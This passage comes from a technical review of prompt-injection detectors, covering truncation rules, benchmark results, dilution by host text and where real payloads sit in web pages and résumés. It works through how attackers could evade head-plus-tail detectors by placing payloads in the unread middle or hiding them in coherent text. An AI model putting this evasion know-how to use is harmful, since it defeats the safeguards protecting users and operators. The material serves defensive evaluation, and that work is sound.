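The test also used only one model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one type of attack, the most effective of the hand-written ones in the benchmark. Because success rates were near 100%, the test could show little difference between positions. A weaker attack or a more resistant model might still reveal lower success in the middle. The team tried the attack on newer models, where it succeeded in an average of 61% of cases for GPT-5.6 and 98% for Qwen3.5-9B, but did not report those results by position.

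The three positions also differ in the kind of text they contain, as well as in their distance from the start. An introduction differs from a methodology section, and the first line of an email differs from the middle of an attachment. Khan and T avoided this problem by placing the same evidence at different positions in similar filler. A comparable experiment with payloads would show how much of the difference comes from position alone.

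Surrounding a payload with more text did not protect the model in this benchmark. In paper review, the attack succeeded 92% of the time when the model received only the abstract and 98% when it received the full paper. Against Meta SecAlign 8B, a version of the same model with extra training to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 0% to 78%. Liu, Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the longer text weakened the defence by itself or by changing the relative positions of the payload and the instructions.

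*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) also found no dip in the middle. It placed the parts of a harmful request in one of four regions of a 16,000-token input, and the region made little difference to how often GPT-oss-120b responded safely. This is only indirect evidence about step 2, because refusing a harmful request differs from resisting an injected instruction.

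### When a weaker payload is still the better attack

Even if payloads in the middle worked less well, step 3 would not follow. An attacker wants to get past the detector as well as influence the model, and a head-plus-tail detector does not read the middle.

Let a_end be the probability that the model obeys a payload near an end of the document, a_mid the probability in the middle, and d the probability that the detector catches a payload at the end. Suppose also that the detector is equally likely to catch payloads that would work and payloads that wouldn't. An attack at the end then succeeds with probability a_end(1 − d), and an attack in the unread middle succeeds with probability a_mid. The attacker does better in the middle if:

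a_mid / a_end > 1 − d

With the code-review figures and a detector that catches 90% of the payloads it reads, an attack would succeed 5.3% of the time with the payload at the front, 8.7% at the end and 85% in the middle. Improving the detector widens the gap between the middle and the two ends, because it lowers the first two rates and leaves the third unchanged.

The same is true if the dip is much deeper. Suppose payloads in the middle worked only 45.6% as often as payloads at the end, a figure borrowed from the worst result in the identifier test. An attacker would still do better in the middle against any detector that drops the middle and catches more than 54.4% of payloads at the end. Dropping the middle is safe only if payloads there almost never work, and none of the position experiments comes close to showing that.

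A payload that works less often can also be worth repeating. If it succeeds 20% of the time and the detector never processes it, planting it in ten documents gives an attacker an 89% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent.

### The detector has its own weak positions

The argument also uses a weakness in the protected model as evidence about the detector. But the two are separate networks with different training, so they can be weak at different input positions.

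*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested a generating model, GPT-4o, and a classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B on noticing errors in long answers. GPT-4o did worst when the error was in the middle. The classifier did best when the error was near the end, and the paper suggests that this came from training on pairs of texts that differ mostly in their later parts. A developer who used GPT-4o's results to predict the classifier's would have expected the classifier to do well on errors near the start too.

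Guard models, which label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, are often worse at detecting unsafe text in the middle of an input. *LongGuard* (2026) placed unsafe text at five positions and found that guard models caught more of it at the two ends of a prompt than at the three positions between. The average gap grew from 6.7 points at about 250 tokens to 30.9 points at about 16,000. In replies, the models caught the most unsafe text at the start at every length, and no more at the end than in the middle.

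The guards differed widely, which the averages don't show. At 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, NemotronReasoning-4B and two others caught far less in the middle than at either end, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B and PolyGuard-7B stayed steady across positions. WildGuard-7B and ShieldGemma-9B caught almost nothing at any position.

Even if a detector is weak in the middle of a document, catching 40% of the payloads there is better than skipping that part and catching none, provided the extra reading doesn't cause too many problems elsewhere. Scanning the document in windows may also avoid much of the weakness, because the detector's accuracy depends on where a passage falls in the window, not in the whole document. A passage at token 1,000 of a 2,000-token document might be near the start of one window and near the end of another, which gives it more than one chance to fall where the detector works well.

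### When past placement is still a useful guide

A better argument for head-plus-tail truncation relies on where attackers are likely to put payloads rather than on how LLMs use the middle of their input. Many attackers control only one slot in a document or don't know the truncation rule, and some reuse a payload that worked elsewhere. If most past payloads appeared near the ends, most of these attackers will probably keep putting them there.

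This can outweigh the risk from a fair number of attackers who adapt. In the first invented case above, where 70% of payloads were at one end or the other, head-plus-tail truncation had 76.6% coverage. If a share s of attackers learn the rule and move their payloads into the gap, coverage falls to (1 − s) × 76.6%, while a random wrapped window has 23.6% coverage whatever the attackers do. Head-plus-tail therefore remains better on average until about 69% of attackers adapt.

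That comparison is only about averages, and the attackers who adapt may be the ones who plan most carefully and do the most damage. A window scan covers both attackers who adapt and those who don't, so the argument is most useful to a developer who can run only one pass per input.

Past payload positions are the most reliable guide to future ones when the attacker doesn't choose the position. For example, a website might always put user comments at the bottom of the page, or an email program might always put the newest message first. Past positions are also more reliable if attackers get no feedback from the detector, since they could use it to find the positions the detector misses. Other attackers may then copy a payload that got through because of its position, without knowing why it worked.

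The records must also come from the same kind of input, since where attackers place text in résumés is weak evidence of where they place it in web pages. Older records may be less useful once a detector is introduced, because attackers had no reason to avoid the ends of the input before then.

A detector's logs can make the rule look better than it is. Suppose 50 payloads are near the ends and 50 are in the middle. A head-plus-tail detector that catches 80% of the payloads it reads will record 40 attacks, all near the ends. A developer who looked only at that log would wrongly conclude that attackers never use the middle.

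To avoid this, the developer could run a window scan on a random sample of inputs and record where the payloads are. In the earlier example of a service with 100,000 tool outputs and 100 attacks a day, though, a 1% sample would contain about one attack a day, so the developer could take weeks to notice that attackers had started putting payloads in the middle.

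## Tests of attack detectors on long inputs

A detector can miss an attack in a long document because truncation removed the payload, because the surrounding text lowered the score of a payload that survived truncation, or because the detector would have missed that payload in any text. Each cause needs a different fix. Published tests show many failures on long inputs, but few separate these causes.

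### Nine detectors on LongPIBench

Liu, Jia and colleagues measured how often attacks succeed and also tested nine detectors on LongPIBench's synthetic documents, 100 for each task. Some detectors are small encoders, and others use an LLM or its internal activity. Each cell of the table gives the false-positive rate, followed by the share of attacks missed.

| Detector | Paper review | Résumé screening | Email summary | Code review |
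|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 43% / 3% | 35% / 0% | 43% / 21% | 23% / 19% |
| DataSentinel | 100% / 0% | 99% / 0% | 77% / 14% | 54% / 0% |
| ProtectAI (DeBERTa) | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| DistilBERT | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Embedding-vector detector | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
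| PIShield | 0% / 34% | 0% / 45% | 0% / 85% | 0% / 13% |
| Prompt Guard | 4% / 62% | 0% / 42% | 1% / 98% | 0% / 37% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75% / 0% | 41% / 0% | 95% / 0% | 73% / 5% |

Two of the nine detectors, ProtectAI and embedding-vector, flagged nothing, and two others, DistilBERT and known-answer detection, flagged every document. PIShield did best, with no false alarms in 100 documents, but it missed 13% to 85% of attacks. The 95% interval for its false-positive rate extends to 3.7%, which would mean about 3,700 false alarms a day at the service in the earlier example.

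Results were similar on real documents, including rejected conference papers and emails from Enron. PIShield again raised no false alarms and missed 18% to 74% of attacks.

Liu, Jia and colleagues do not state how each detector handled text beyond its input limit, so it is hard to tell how much of this is due to length. They also do not give the payload's position in this test, but the end was probably the default, because the benchmark's main attack-success rates match those for payloads at the end in all four tasks. If the ProtectAI detector processed only the first 512 tokens, a payload at the end would have been cut off. The detector would then have missed every attack and raised few false alarms, which matches its results.

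Other studies suggest some of these detectors would have failed on short text too. Liu excluded a DistilBERT detector, apparently the one tested on LongPIBench, from the fifteen-detector comparison because it flagged every harmless passage of 80 to 220 words from software documentation. It also flagged two of five plain sentences, including one about the weather. Its 100% false-positive rate on LongPIBench may therefore be unrelated to input length.

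### The same detectors on short and long text

In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on four collections of short texts and two of long ones. When a detector couldn't read a long text in one pass, they split the text into segments and treated the whole text as an attack if the detector flagged any segment. The table gives the range of results across the collections.

| Detector | Short harmless texts flagged | Long harmless texts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
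|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 0–1% | 100% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 98–99% | 53–100% | 0% |
| TaskTracker | 0–5% | 71–86% | 9–69% | 22–34% |
| ProtectAI (DeBERTa) | 1–23% | 13–22% | 81–100% | 69–89% |
| PIGuard | 0–3% | 0% | 26–100% | 100% |
| PIShield | 0–1% | 0–2% | 0–1% | 0–2% |

DataSentinel and Attention Tracker flagged almost no short harmless texts but almost every long harmless text. Their main problem with long inputs was false alarms, which truncation does not explain. ProtectAI's detector missed at least 81% of attacks in every short collection, so its failure on LongPIBench is weak evidence that length caused the misses. PIGuard missed every long attack, but it also missed at least 97% of attacks in three of the four short collections.

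The short and long collections used different attacks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. The long texts also contained three copies of the payload at random positions, which made the payload easier to find.

The extra copies may partly explain why PIShield missed at most 2% of long attacks here but up to 85% on LongPIBench. PIShield runs a text through an 8-billion-parameter LLM and classifies the internal vector of the last token. Zou and colleagues trained it on texts of up to 10,000 words, so truncation probably didn't cause its misses. A single payload may have had too little effect on that vector, or the LongPIBench attacks may have differed too much from those in its training data.

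### How host text hides a visible payload

Dilution is the fall in a detector's score when host text surrounds a payload that is within its input. *Confidently Wrong* measured it by scoring the same instructions alone and inside documents short enough for the detectors to process in full. ProtectAI v2's average attack probability for one set of instructions fell from 0.523 alone to 0.070 inside host documents. For a second set, it fell from 0.226 to 0.086.

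Embedding an instruction also makes the input longer, so a second experiment separated the effects of length and content by surrounding the first set of instructions with up to 600 characters of either coherent text or meaningless padding. At 600 characters, roughly 100 words, the average score was 0.007 in coherent text and 0.600 in padding, so length alone can't explain the fall. Khan and T found something similar in Laya, which did worst when the filler resembled its normal inputs.

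The padding result is harder to interpret because *Confidently Wrong* reports no score for padding without an instruction. The detector may have flagged the padding rather than the instruction. Either way, a test that lengthened documents with meaningless text would overstate how well ProtectAI v2 finds payloads in real documents.

Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models showed little dilution on the first set of instructions because their scores averaged below 0.05 even without host text. They largely failed to recognise the payloads, so adding host text could lower their scores only slightly.

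A lower average score matters only if it changes which inputs the detector flags. *Confidently Wrong* set ProtectAI v2's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless short prompts, then applied the same threshold to documents. The detector caught 30.7% of one group of embedded attacks but flagged 39.7% of the harmless host documents. Its AUROC was 0.42, slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance, so a harmless document scored higher than one containing an attack more often than not.

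Resetting the threshold on the host documents cut false alarms to 1%, but ProtectAI v2 then missed 99.3% of these attacks. The Prompt Guard 2 models missed 96% and 100% after the same reset. Truncation removed nothing from these documents, so a better truncation rule would not have prevented the failures.

### Smaller segments and more false alarms

Liu, Jia and colleagues used LongPIBench to test whether splitting documents into smaller segments helps detectors find payloads that host text might otherwise hide. They again treated a document as an attack if the detector flagged any segment. With larger segments, most detectors missed more attacks but raised fewer false alarms. No segment size gave a good balance between the two.

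Segmentation covers the whole document, so if the segments fit within the detector's limit, the extra misses with larger segments suggest that host text diluted the payload, rather than that truncation removed it. Smaller segments split more payloads at their boundaries, which should have increased misses, but having less host text around the payload evidently more than offset this.

A window scan with 512-token windows may still leave too much host text around the payload. A window that contains a 40-token payload has room for 472 other tokens, over three times as much text as the 600 characters that reduced ProtectAI v2's score to 0.007. Windows small enough to avoid this would be far more numerous, which would increase false alarms, as described earlier.

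Liu, Jia and colleagues report the two error rates for each segment size in the segmentation test, but these do not prove that every size is equally poor. With a fixed threshold, using more segments usually raises both detections and false alarms. A fair comparison, which they do not report, would reset the threshold for each size so that the detector flags the same share of harmless documents, then compare the attacks caught.

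Szczepaniak and colleagues tested DeFuse, their detector with 15-word windows, on documents of seven lengths. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged every harmless 2,000-word document. But it still ranked attacks above harmless documents almost perfectly, so a higher threshold could have removed most of the false alarms. Because the payload was always at the midpoint, the test does not show whether its position affects detection.

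### Fifteen detectors on the same tool outputs

Liu compares fifteen detectors by the share of attacks each catches at a 1% false positive rate, which avoids the problem of different thresholds. The test inputs come from replaying the tool calls in two agent benchmarks, so they are the kind of text an agent's detector would screen.

AgentDojo comes with a correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without an LLM and recorded the outputs, which were harmless because nobody had inserted an attack. Liu then placed attacks in the simulated inboxes, calendars and other data, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it had changed. Liu had first tried searching the outputs for the attack text, which was less reliable because AgentDojo adds line breaks when it prints long text. That search marked every output containing one type of attack as harmless.

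The main AgentDojo test had 585 harmless and 432 injected outputs. Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu put the attacks in product names, which an outside seller might control. That test had 1,533 harmless and 584 injected outputs. The third benchmark, BIPIA, inserts attacks at the start, middle or end of emails, tables and programming answers.

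| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (smaller) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

None of the other seven detectors caught more than 69% of attacks on any benchmark. A detector's rank on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its rank on another. Liu measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. Rankings by false-positive rate were more similar between the agent benchmarks, with a τ of 0.67.

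### The form of the training inputs

Liu attributes much of this pattern to the form of the text in each detector's training data. PIGuard, which did best on BIPIA, had trained on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, but not on the attacks used in the test. It had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. This gave it no visible advantage on τ-bench, where it caught 52.1% of outputs with one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of outputs with one of the other nine.

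The Horizon-Labs detector, which was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, led both agent benchmarks. Liu found no exact overlap between the five relevant parts of its training data and any of the benchmark attacks. This is good evidence that a detector can lead without such overlap, but weaker evidence that Horizon-Labs led because of the form of its training inputs. Only Horizon-Labs and one other detector had training data public enough to check, and the two differ in other ways, including how much text they can read.

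*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives broader evidence that attack classifiers learn features of particular collections. Fomin trained classifiers on an LLM's internal activity using 18 collections of attacks and harmless prompts. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 on test texts from the collections used in training, but 0.912 on collections left out of training. Across four LLMs, the drop was between 0.080 and 0.165. A separate classifier identified a text's collection with 96.6% accuracy, so a detector could do well by recognising the source instead of the attack.

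A detector trained on short prompts may do badly on long documents even if it reads every token. A test should take its attacks and harmless documents from the same sources.

### What the fifteen-detector study cannot show about truncation

Liu ran each detector as its developer recommends, which meant truncating long inputs for most of them. Liu tested no detector under more than one truncation rule, and did not break down the results by text length or payload position, even for BIPIA, where position varied. The study therefore can't show how many misses truncation caused or whether keeping a different part of the text would have prevented them. Two larger LLMs that Liu tested as judges also received shortened text, with each tool output limited to 6,000 characters.

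The results put a rough limit on truncation's effect. Prismor processed at most 512 tokens but caught 72.2% of AgentDojo attacks. It could hardly have caught attacks that were cut from its input, so at least part of the payload must have survived truncation in at least roughly 72% of cases. PIGuard had the same limit and caught 2.1%, so truncation can explain only a small part of the difference between them, although their tokenizers split text differently. On BIPIA, PIGuard's 95.1% detection rate similarly implies that few payloads fell outside its first 512 tokens. These benchmarks therefore mostly test whether detectors recognise payloads that fall within their input limit.

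### The missing comparison

No published test seems to compare head-only, tail-only and head-plus-tail truncation on the same attack inputs while varying the payload's position. Khan and T ran this kind of comparison on multiple-choice questions. Liu, Jia and colleagues varied the payload's position but measured attack success, not detection. LongGuard varied the position of unsafe text but did not compare truncation rules.

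*Payload-Aware Intrusion Detection with CMAE and Large Language Models* (2025) tested a system that detects attacks in the contents of network packets. Most attack packets had contents of 1,500 bytes or less, but some were longer. Reading 3,000 bytes instead of 1,500 cut the number of missed attacks to about one-ninth. The size of the improvement may differ for documents, but the result shows that a small share of long inputs can account for most of a detector's misses.

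*Prompt Overflow* (2026) showed that attackers can exploit differences between the text a guardrail inspects and the text the model processes, so the missing comparison matters in practice.

### A test that would settle the question

A suitable experiment would place the same payloads in the same host documents and vary document length, payload position and truncation rule. It could use documents of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, with the payload at eleven evenly spaced positions from start to end. Each document would go through head-only, tail-only, head-plus-tail and middle-only truncation, plus a window scan. With 400 payloads, that makes 88,000 combinations per detector, slightly fewer than Khan and T scored, though the scan needs several passes for each long document.

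The 500-token documents would fit within a 510-token budget, so any effect of position in them would come from the detector rather than truncation. Testing a few extra positions near each cut would show how much a partly visible payload helps detection.

The test set should also include every host document without an attack, preferably with a harmless passage of similar length in the payload's place. Otherwise a detector might score well by reacting to the interruption rather than to the attack. The hosts should be real documents of the kind the detector will screen, because meaningless padding can raise scores and formatting can change them. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate barely changed.

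**Separate results for visible and cut payloads.** Let C be the share of payloads left in view, V the share of those that the detector catches, and F the false-positive rate on the text that remains when truncation removes the payload. Leaving aside partly visible payloads:

detection rate = C × V + (1 − C) × F

Two detectors can have the same overall detection rate for different reasons. Suppose F is 1% and each detector catches 40% of attacks. The first receives only half of the payloads and catches 79% of those. The second receives all of them and catches 40%. A window scan would greatly improve the first detector, but the second needs better training or smaller windows.

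Each truncation rule should have its own threshold, set on long harmless documents that are not part of the final test. Otherwise, a window scan would catch more attacks partly by raising more false alarms. *PromptShield* chose thresholds on its own evaluation data and now recommends using separate validation data. About 1,500 documents would be enough to measure a 1% false-positive rate to within half a percentage point. The false-positive rate should still be reported by document length, because one threshold can produce very different rates on short and long documents.

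*PromptShield* also shows that a detection rate can fall sharply on new data. Meta reported that the first Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. On the *PromptShield* benchmark, it caught 12.8% at about the same false-positive rate, which required raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99988.

The main result should be the detection rate at the attack position where the detector does worst, with a confidence interval. With 100 cases at a position, the 95% interval is about ten percentage points either way when the detection rate is near 50%. With 400 cases, it is about five points either way.

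Choosing the lowest of several results also makes a detector look worse than it is. If a detector's true detection rate were 50% at all eleven positions, and each position were tested independently with 100 cases, the lowest result would average about 42%. Researchers could avoid this bias by using half of the payloads to find the worst position and the other half to measure detection there. These intervals would overstate the uncertainty in differences between truncation rules, because every rule would be tested on the same payloads and host documents.

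## Truncation rules in released systems and where real payloads sit

Developers have had to choose truncation rules without a published test of how those rules affect attack detection. They document what they chose and occasionally why. Records of injections on real web pages and in real résumés might show whether those rules suit current payloads, but only if the records include where in the text the payloads were.

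### What developers document

According to the developers' model cards, which Liu followed, ten of the fifteen detectors read 512 tokens at a time, one reads 1,024 and four read 2,048. Newer detectors tend to have higher limits. All six from 2023 and 2024 read 512 tokens, but only one of the four from 2026 does.

Eleven of the fifteen models truncate inputs that exceed their token limit. Liu doesn't record which end they cut, but the common libraries cut on the right by default, so most of them probably use head-only truncation. The other four models read the whole input in pieces, and Liu took the highest score among the pieces. Sheltron's pieces overlap. Meta's three Prompt Guard models use 512-token segments, and if those don't overlap, some payloads will be split between two segments. Meta's *Prompt Guard* recommends replacing the first version with one of the two Prompt Guard 2 models.

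The commercial product Arthur Shield uses head-plus-tail truncation. According to Arthur's documentation page *Prompt Injection*, last updated in about November 2025, the detector "truncates texts from the middle after 512 WordPiece tokens", or roughly 400 words. The page doesn't explain why or specify how much of each end the detector keeps.

| Detector | Year | Tokens per pass | Longer inputs |
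|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS, ProtectAI v1 | 2023 | 512 | Cuts, end not stated |
| ProtectAI v2 and v2-small, TestSavant | 2024 | 512 | Cuts, end not stated |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 2024 | 512 | Reads in segments |
| PIGuard | 2025 | 512 | Cuts, end not stated |
| Prompt Guard 2 (both sizes) | 2025 | 512 | Reads in segments |
| Qualifire Sentinel, Sentinel v2 | 2025 | 2,048 | Cuts, end not stated |
| Arthur Shield | 2025 (documentation) | 512 | Removes the middle |
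| Prismor | 2026 | 512 | Cuts, end not stated |
| Wolf Defender, Horizon-Labs | 2026 | 2,048 | Cuts, end not stated |
| Sheltron | 2026 | 1,024 | Reads in overlapping windows |

Arthur Shield's detector screens the user's prompt, so an attacker may control the entire input, including the part that truncation removes. Arthur's published accuracy figures correspond to a test of 38 prompts, in which the detector caught 15 of 20 attacks and flagged none of the 18 harmless prompts. Arthur doesn't report the prompts' lengths, so the figures don't show whether the detector misses attacks placed in the removed part.

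Some commercial products scan the whole input. F5's *Prompt Guard* describes a processor in the company's AI Gateway that splits inputs and responses into overlapping chunks and scores them in batches.

### A complaint about long text

A user called gabrieleai had reported by June 2024, in *Long text is systematically not detected*, that Protect AI's detector missed injections placed after almost any Wikipedia article. A developer replied that one reason was the limited context length of BERT models. The developers planned to try longer windows but thought it better to use different truncation methods when running the model. The reply linked to their code in LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit that screens LLM inputs and outputs.

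Truncation probably doesn't explain the example in the complaint. The article text and payload total about 290 words, or roughly 380 tokens at the English average of 1.3 tokens per word, so they should have fit within a 512-token detector's limit. Dilution is a likelier cause, since about 100 words of coherent text brought ProtectAI v2's average score close to zero in *Confidently Wrong*. A different truncation rule would therefore help only with longer inputs, and perhaps not with all of those.

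The LLM Guard example in Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* checks the full text at once, but the page suggests that a different matching setting might improve accuracy on longer prompts. Protect AI had added sentence-by-sentence matching to several scanners, including this one, to improve accuracy, though it makes them slower.

Scoring sentences separately is like scanning with very small windows, so it reduces dilution but raises more false alarms. A 2,000-token document contains about 77 sentences of 20 words each. With a 1% false-positive rate per sentence and independent errors, 54% of harmless documents of that length would trigger an alarm.

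Protect AI is unlikely to develop these options further. AppSec Santa's *LLM Guard*, a third-party listing, reports that the company has archived the project and no longer maintains its models.

### Removing the middle to protect the template

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) dropped the middle of long prompts to preserve a guard model's instructions, a reason unrelated to payloads. The paper studied how to adapt a guard model to new jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. It used Meta's Llama-Guard-2, which has 8 billion parameters and reads each prompt inside a template with instructions at both ends. When the template and prompt together exceeded the 8,192-token limit, removing the middle of the prompt left all the instructions in place.

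This is a good reason to preserve the template, but it isn't evidence of where in the prompt a jailbreak is likely to be. A developer can also preserve the template by shortening the user's text before inserting it. Head-only or tail-only truncation of that text would then keep the instructions just as well as removing the middle.

Following Prismor's model card means cutting the entire assembled prompt at 512 tokens. On long inputs, this removes the part of the template that marks where the model's answer should begin. Liu therefore had to shorten only the text and leave the template intact.

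In the same study, Peng and colleagues used a different rule when they had another LLM write variations on known jailbreaks. If an example conversation was too long for that model, they removed turns from the front. They didn't compare truncation rules in either case, so their study can't show whether removing the middle made the guard better or worse at detecting jailbreaks.

### AgentDoG and long records of an agent's work

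Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) removed the middle of much longer inputs in *Blocking at the Boundary*. Their benchmark tests auditors, which decide whether to block an agent's next action based on the user's task, a record of the agent's work so far and the action itself. An action should be blocked only if an injection caused it and it advances the attacker's goal. The benchmark has 1,320 cases from Claude Code and 1,792 from Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI.

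One auditor, AgentDoG, is a 4-billion-parameter safety model. When an input exceeded 15,360 tokens, the software removed the middle. This affected 228 Claude Code cases (17.3%) and 756 Codex cases (42.2%). AgentDoG's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on actions it should block and actions it should allow, was 49.6% on Claude Code and 52.4% on Codex, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Liu, Han and colleagues think truncation probably contributed to this result but don't treat it as the proven cause.

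Their figures show that truncation can't be the whole explanation, at least for Claude Code. AgentDoG was right in 50.8% of the Claude Code cases. Even if it had got every truncated case wrong, its accuracy on the cases it read in full would have been only 61%. An auditor that allowed every action would have been right in 56% of all cases in that set. AgentDoG also had slightly higher balanced accuracy on the Codex cases, where truncation was more than twice as common, although the two sets differ in other ways.

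Keeping both ends makes some sense for an auditor, because the user's task is near the beginning and the action to be judged is at the end. But the payload may be in the middle. In one of the benchmark's attacks, it arrives in a tool's reply three significant steps before the harmful action. If truncation removes that reply, the auditor's input still includes the action but not the evidence that an injection caused it. Payloads in tool descriptions or in memory loaded at the start of a run are more likely to be kept.

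The team excluded another auditor, TS-Guard, because it accepts only 4,096 tokens and its developers don't specify how to shorten longer inputs. Even the shortest case in the benchmark had about 8,500 tokens. To include TS-Guard, the team would have had to invent a truncation rule, which would have partly determined the result.

### Injections on the web

Knowing where real payloads sit would give developers some basis for choosing which part of a text to keep. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) describe the largest collection in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases associated with prompt injection, and added results from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected servers. After checking the matches, they counted 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

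Of these, 7,887 were in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page and browsers don't display. Another 7,216 were in page bodies, and 284 were in site-wide files such as sitemaps. Outside the headers, injections were most often in ordinary HTML elements, with 4,608 found there. Others were in code comments, page metadata and structured data for search engines.

Most of these injections probably aren't attempts to get past a detector. Site operators were responsible for 80.6% of the injections in the crawl. Many were meant to disrupt scrapers, restrict the reuse of content or identify automated visitors. Only 1.8% were in comments and other user posts, which are the closest match to the case where an attacker controls one slot in someone else's page.

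Khodayari and colleagues reported screen positions for the 236 injections visible to human readers, and 69% were at the top left, in the page's header area. This is weak evidence for head-only truncation, because visible injections are just 1.5% of the total and people who hide text may place it differently.

### Why a channel is not a token position

The web study's figures on payload placement cover channels, types of page element and areas of the screen. They don't give a payload's offset in the text that a detector receives, which depends on how the application converts the page to text.

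Whether a detector receives a payload in an HTTP header depends on what the application passes to it. If the application passes the raw server response, the headers come first, so head-only truncation would probably keep the payload. If the application extracts only the page's text, the payload reaches neither the detector nor the protected model.

Hidden text in the page body may survive extraction even though human readers can't see it. A program that only strips HTML tags keeps such text in source order, which can differ from the layout on the screen. Text at the top left of a page may come last in the source, so even a visible injection's screen position doesn't reliably indicate its token offset.

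Format also changes the input's length. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 LLMs to summarise 100 pages in several formats. With raw server responses, 25.8% of runs ended in errors, compared with 0.7% for plain text. The team attributed the errors with raw responses to inputs that exceeded the models' context windows. A page that fits within a detector's limit as plain text might need heavy truncation as HTML, and the added markup could push the payload into the part that is dropped.

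To use these records to choose a truncation rule, researchers would need to convert each page into the format a particular application uses, then count the tokens before and after the payload. They could then calculate how many payloads each rule would have kept at a given token budget. Counts for plain text might not apply to an agent that reads HTML.

### Injections in résumés

Résumés have a more regular structure, but much less data is available. Akdemir and Levy published 13 injections from real résumés in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, a paper from the job site Indeed, presented in September 2025. Ten were in the summary field and three in the skills field. In every case they identified, the job seeker used very small white text to hide the injection from human recruiters.

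The 13 injections are examples rather than a random sample, so the split doesn't show how common each placement is. The field names also give only an approximate position. A summary usually comes near the start of a résumé, but a skills section could be near either end.

Other text in the input can also change a payload's position. Indeed's system gives the LLM a job description along with the résumé. If a detector received both, with a 600-token job description first, a payload at the very start of the résumé, in the opening line of the summary, would start after token 600. Head-only truncation with a 510-token budget would drop it.

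In their experiments, Akdemir and Levy inserted payloads between the work experience and education sections, although the payloads in their real examples were in two other places. This was reasonable for testing whether LLMs followed the injected instructions. But a developer who used the same modified résumés to compare truncation rules would learn mainly about that one position, and might choose a rule that cut out the summary, where most of the published examples had their payloads.

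### What past payloads can show

In the web study, 54 prompt templates accounted for 95% of the injections, which suggests that many people copy one another. People who copy an injection's wording may also copy its placement, so counting payload offsets could show where the most common payloads currently sit.

Some placements also last a long time. Among the copies the team found from a year before the October 2025 crawl, 65.8% already contained an injection. This figure leaves out injections that had disappeared before the crawl, so it doesn't show how long a typical one lasts. When the team revisited the injections in HTML elements in January 2026, it could no longer find about a third of them. Some sites may have removed the text, while others may have shown automated browsers a different page.

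The pattern also depends on whether researchers count injections or hosts. Headers carried 51% of injections but appeared on about 80% of affected hosts. One host had 1,262 injections from the same template, so counting each injection separately would give that site's placement more weight than a thousand sites with one injection each. For a detector, the best weighting would reflect how often the application reads each page, which neither count measures.

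Injections that nobody found are a bigger problem. Khodayari and colleagues used a phrase search because running machine-learning detectors on more than a billion pages would have cost too much. The search wasn't limited to the starts and ends of pages, so it avoids the bias of a head-plus-tail detector's log, but it could miss any injection that used none of the listed phrases. Someone careful enough to avoid familiar wording may also choose a less obvious position, so the missed payloads may sit in different parts of the page from the recorded ones, which could change whether truncation removes them.

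These records also can't show how attackers will respond once they know a detector's truncation rule. Arthur's documentation is public, for example, but neither collection separates people who had read such a rule from people who hadn't. Measuring the response would require records of payload positions from before and after a widely used detector's rule became public, preferably with similar sites or applications that didn't use the detector for comparison. Even then, the records would cover only the payloads that researchers found.
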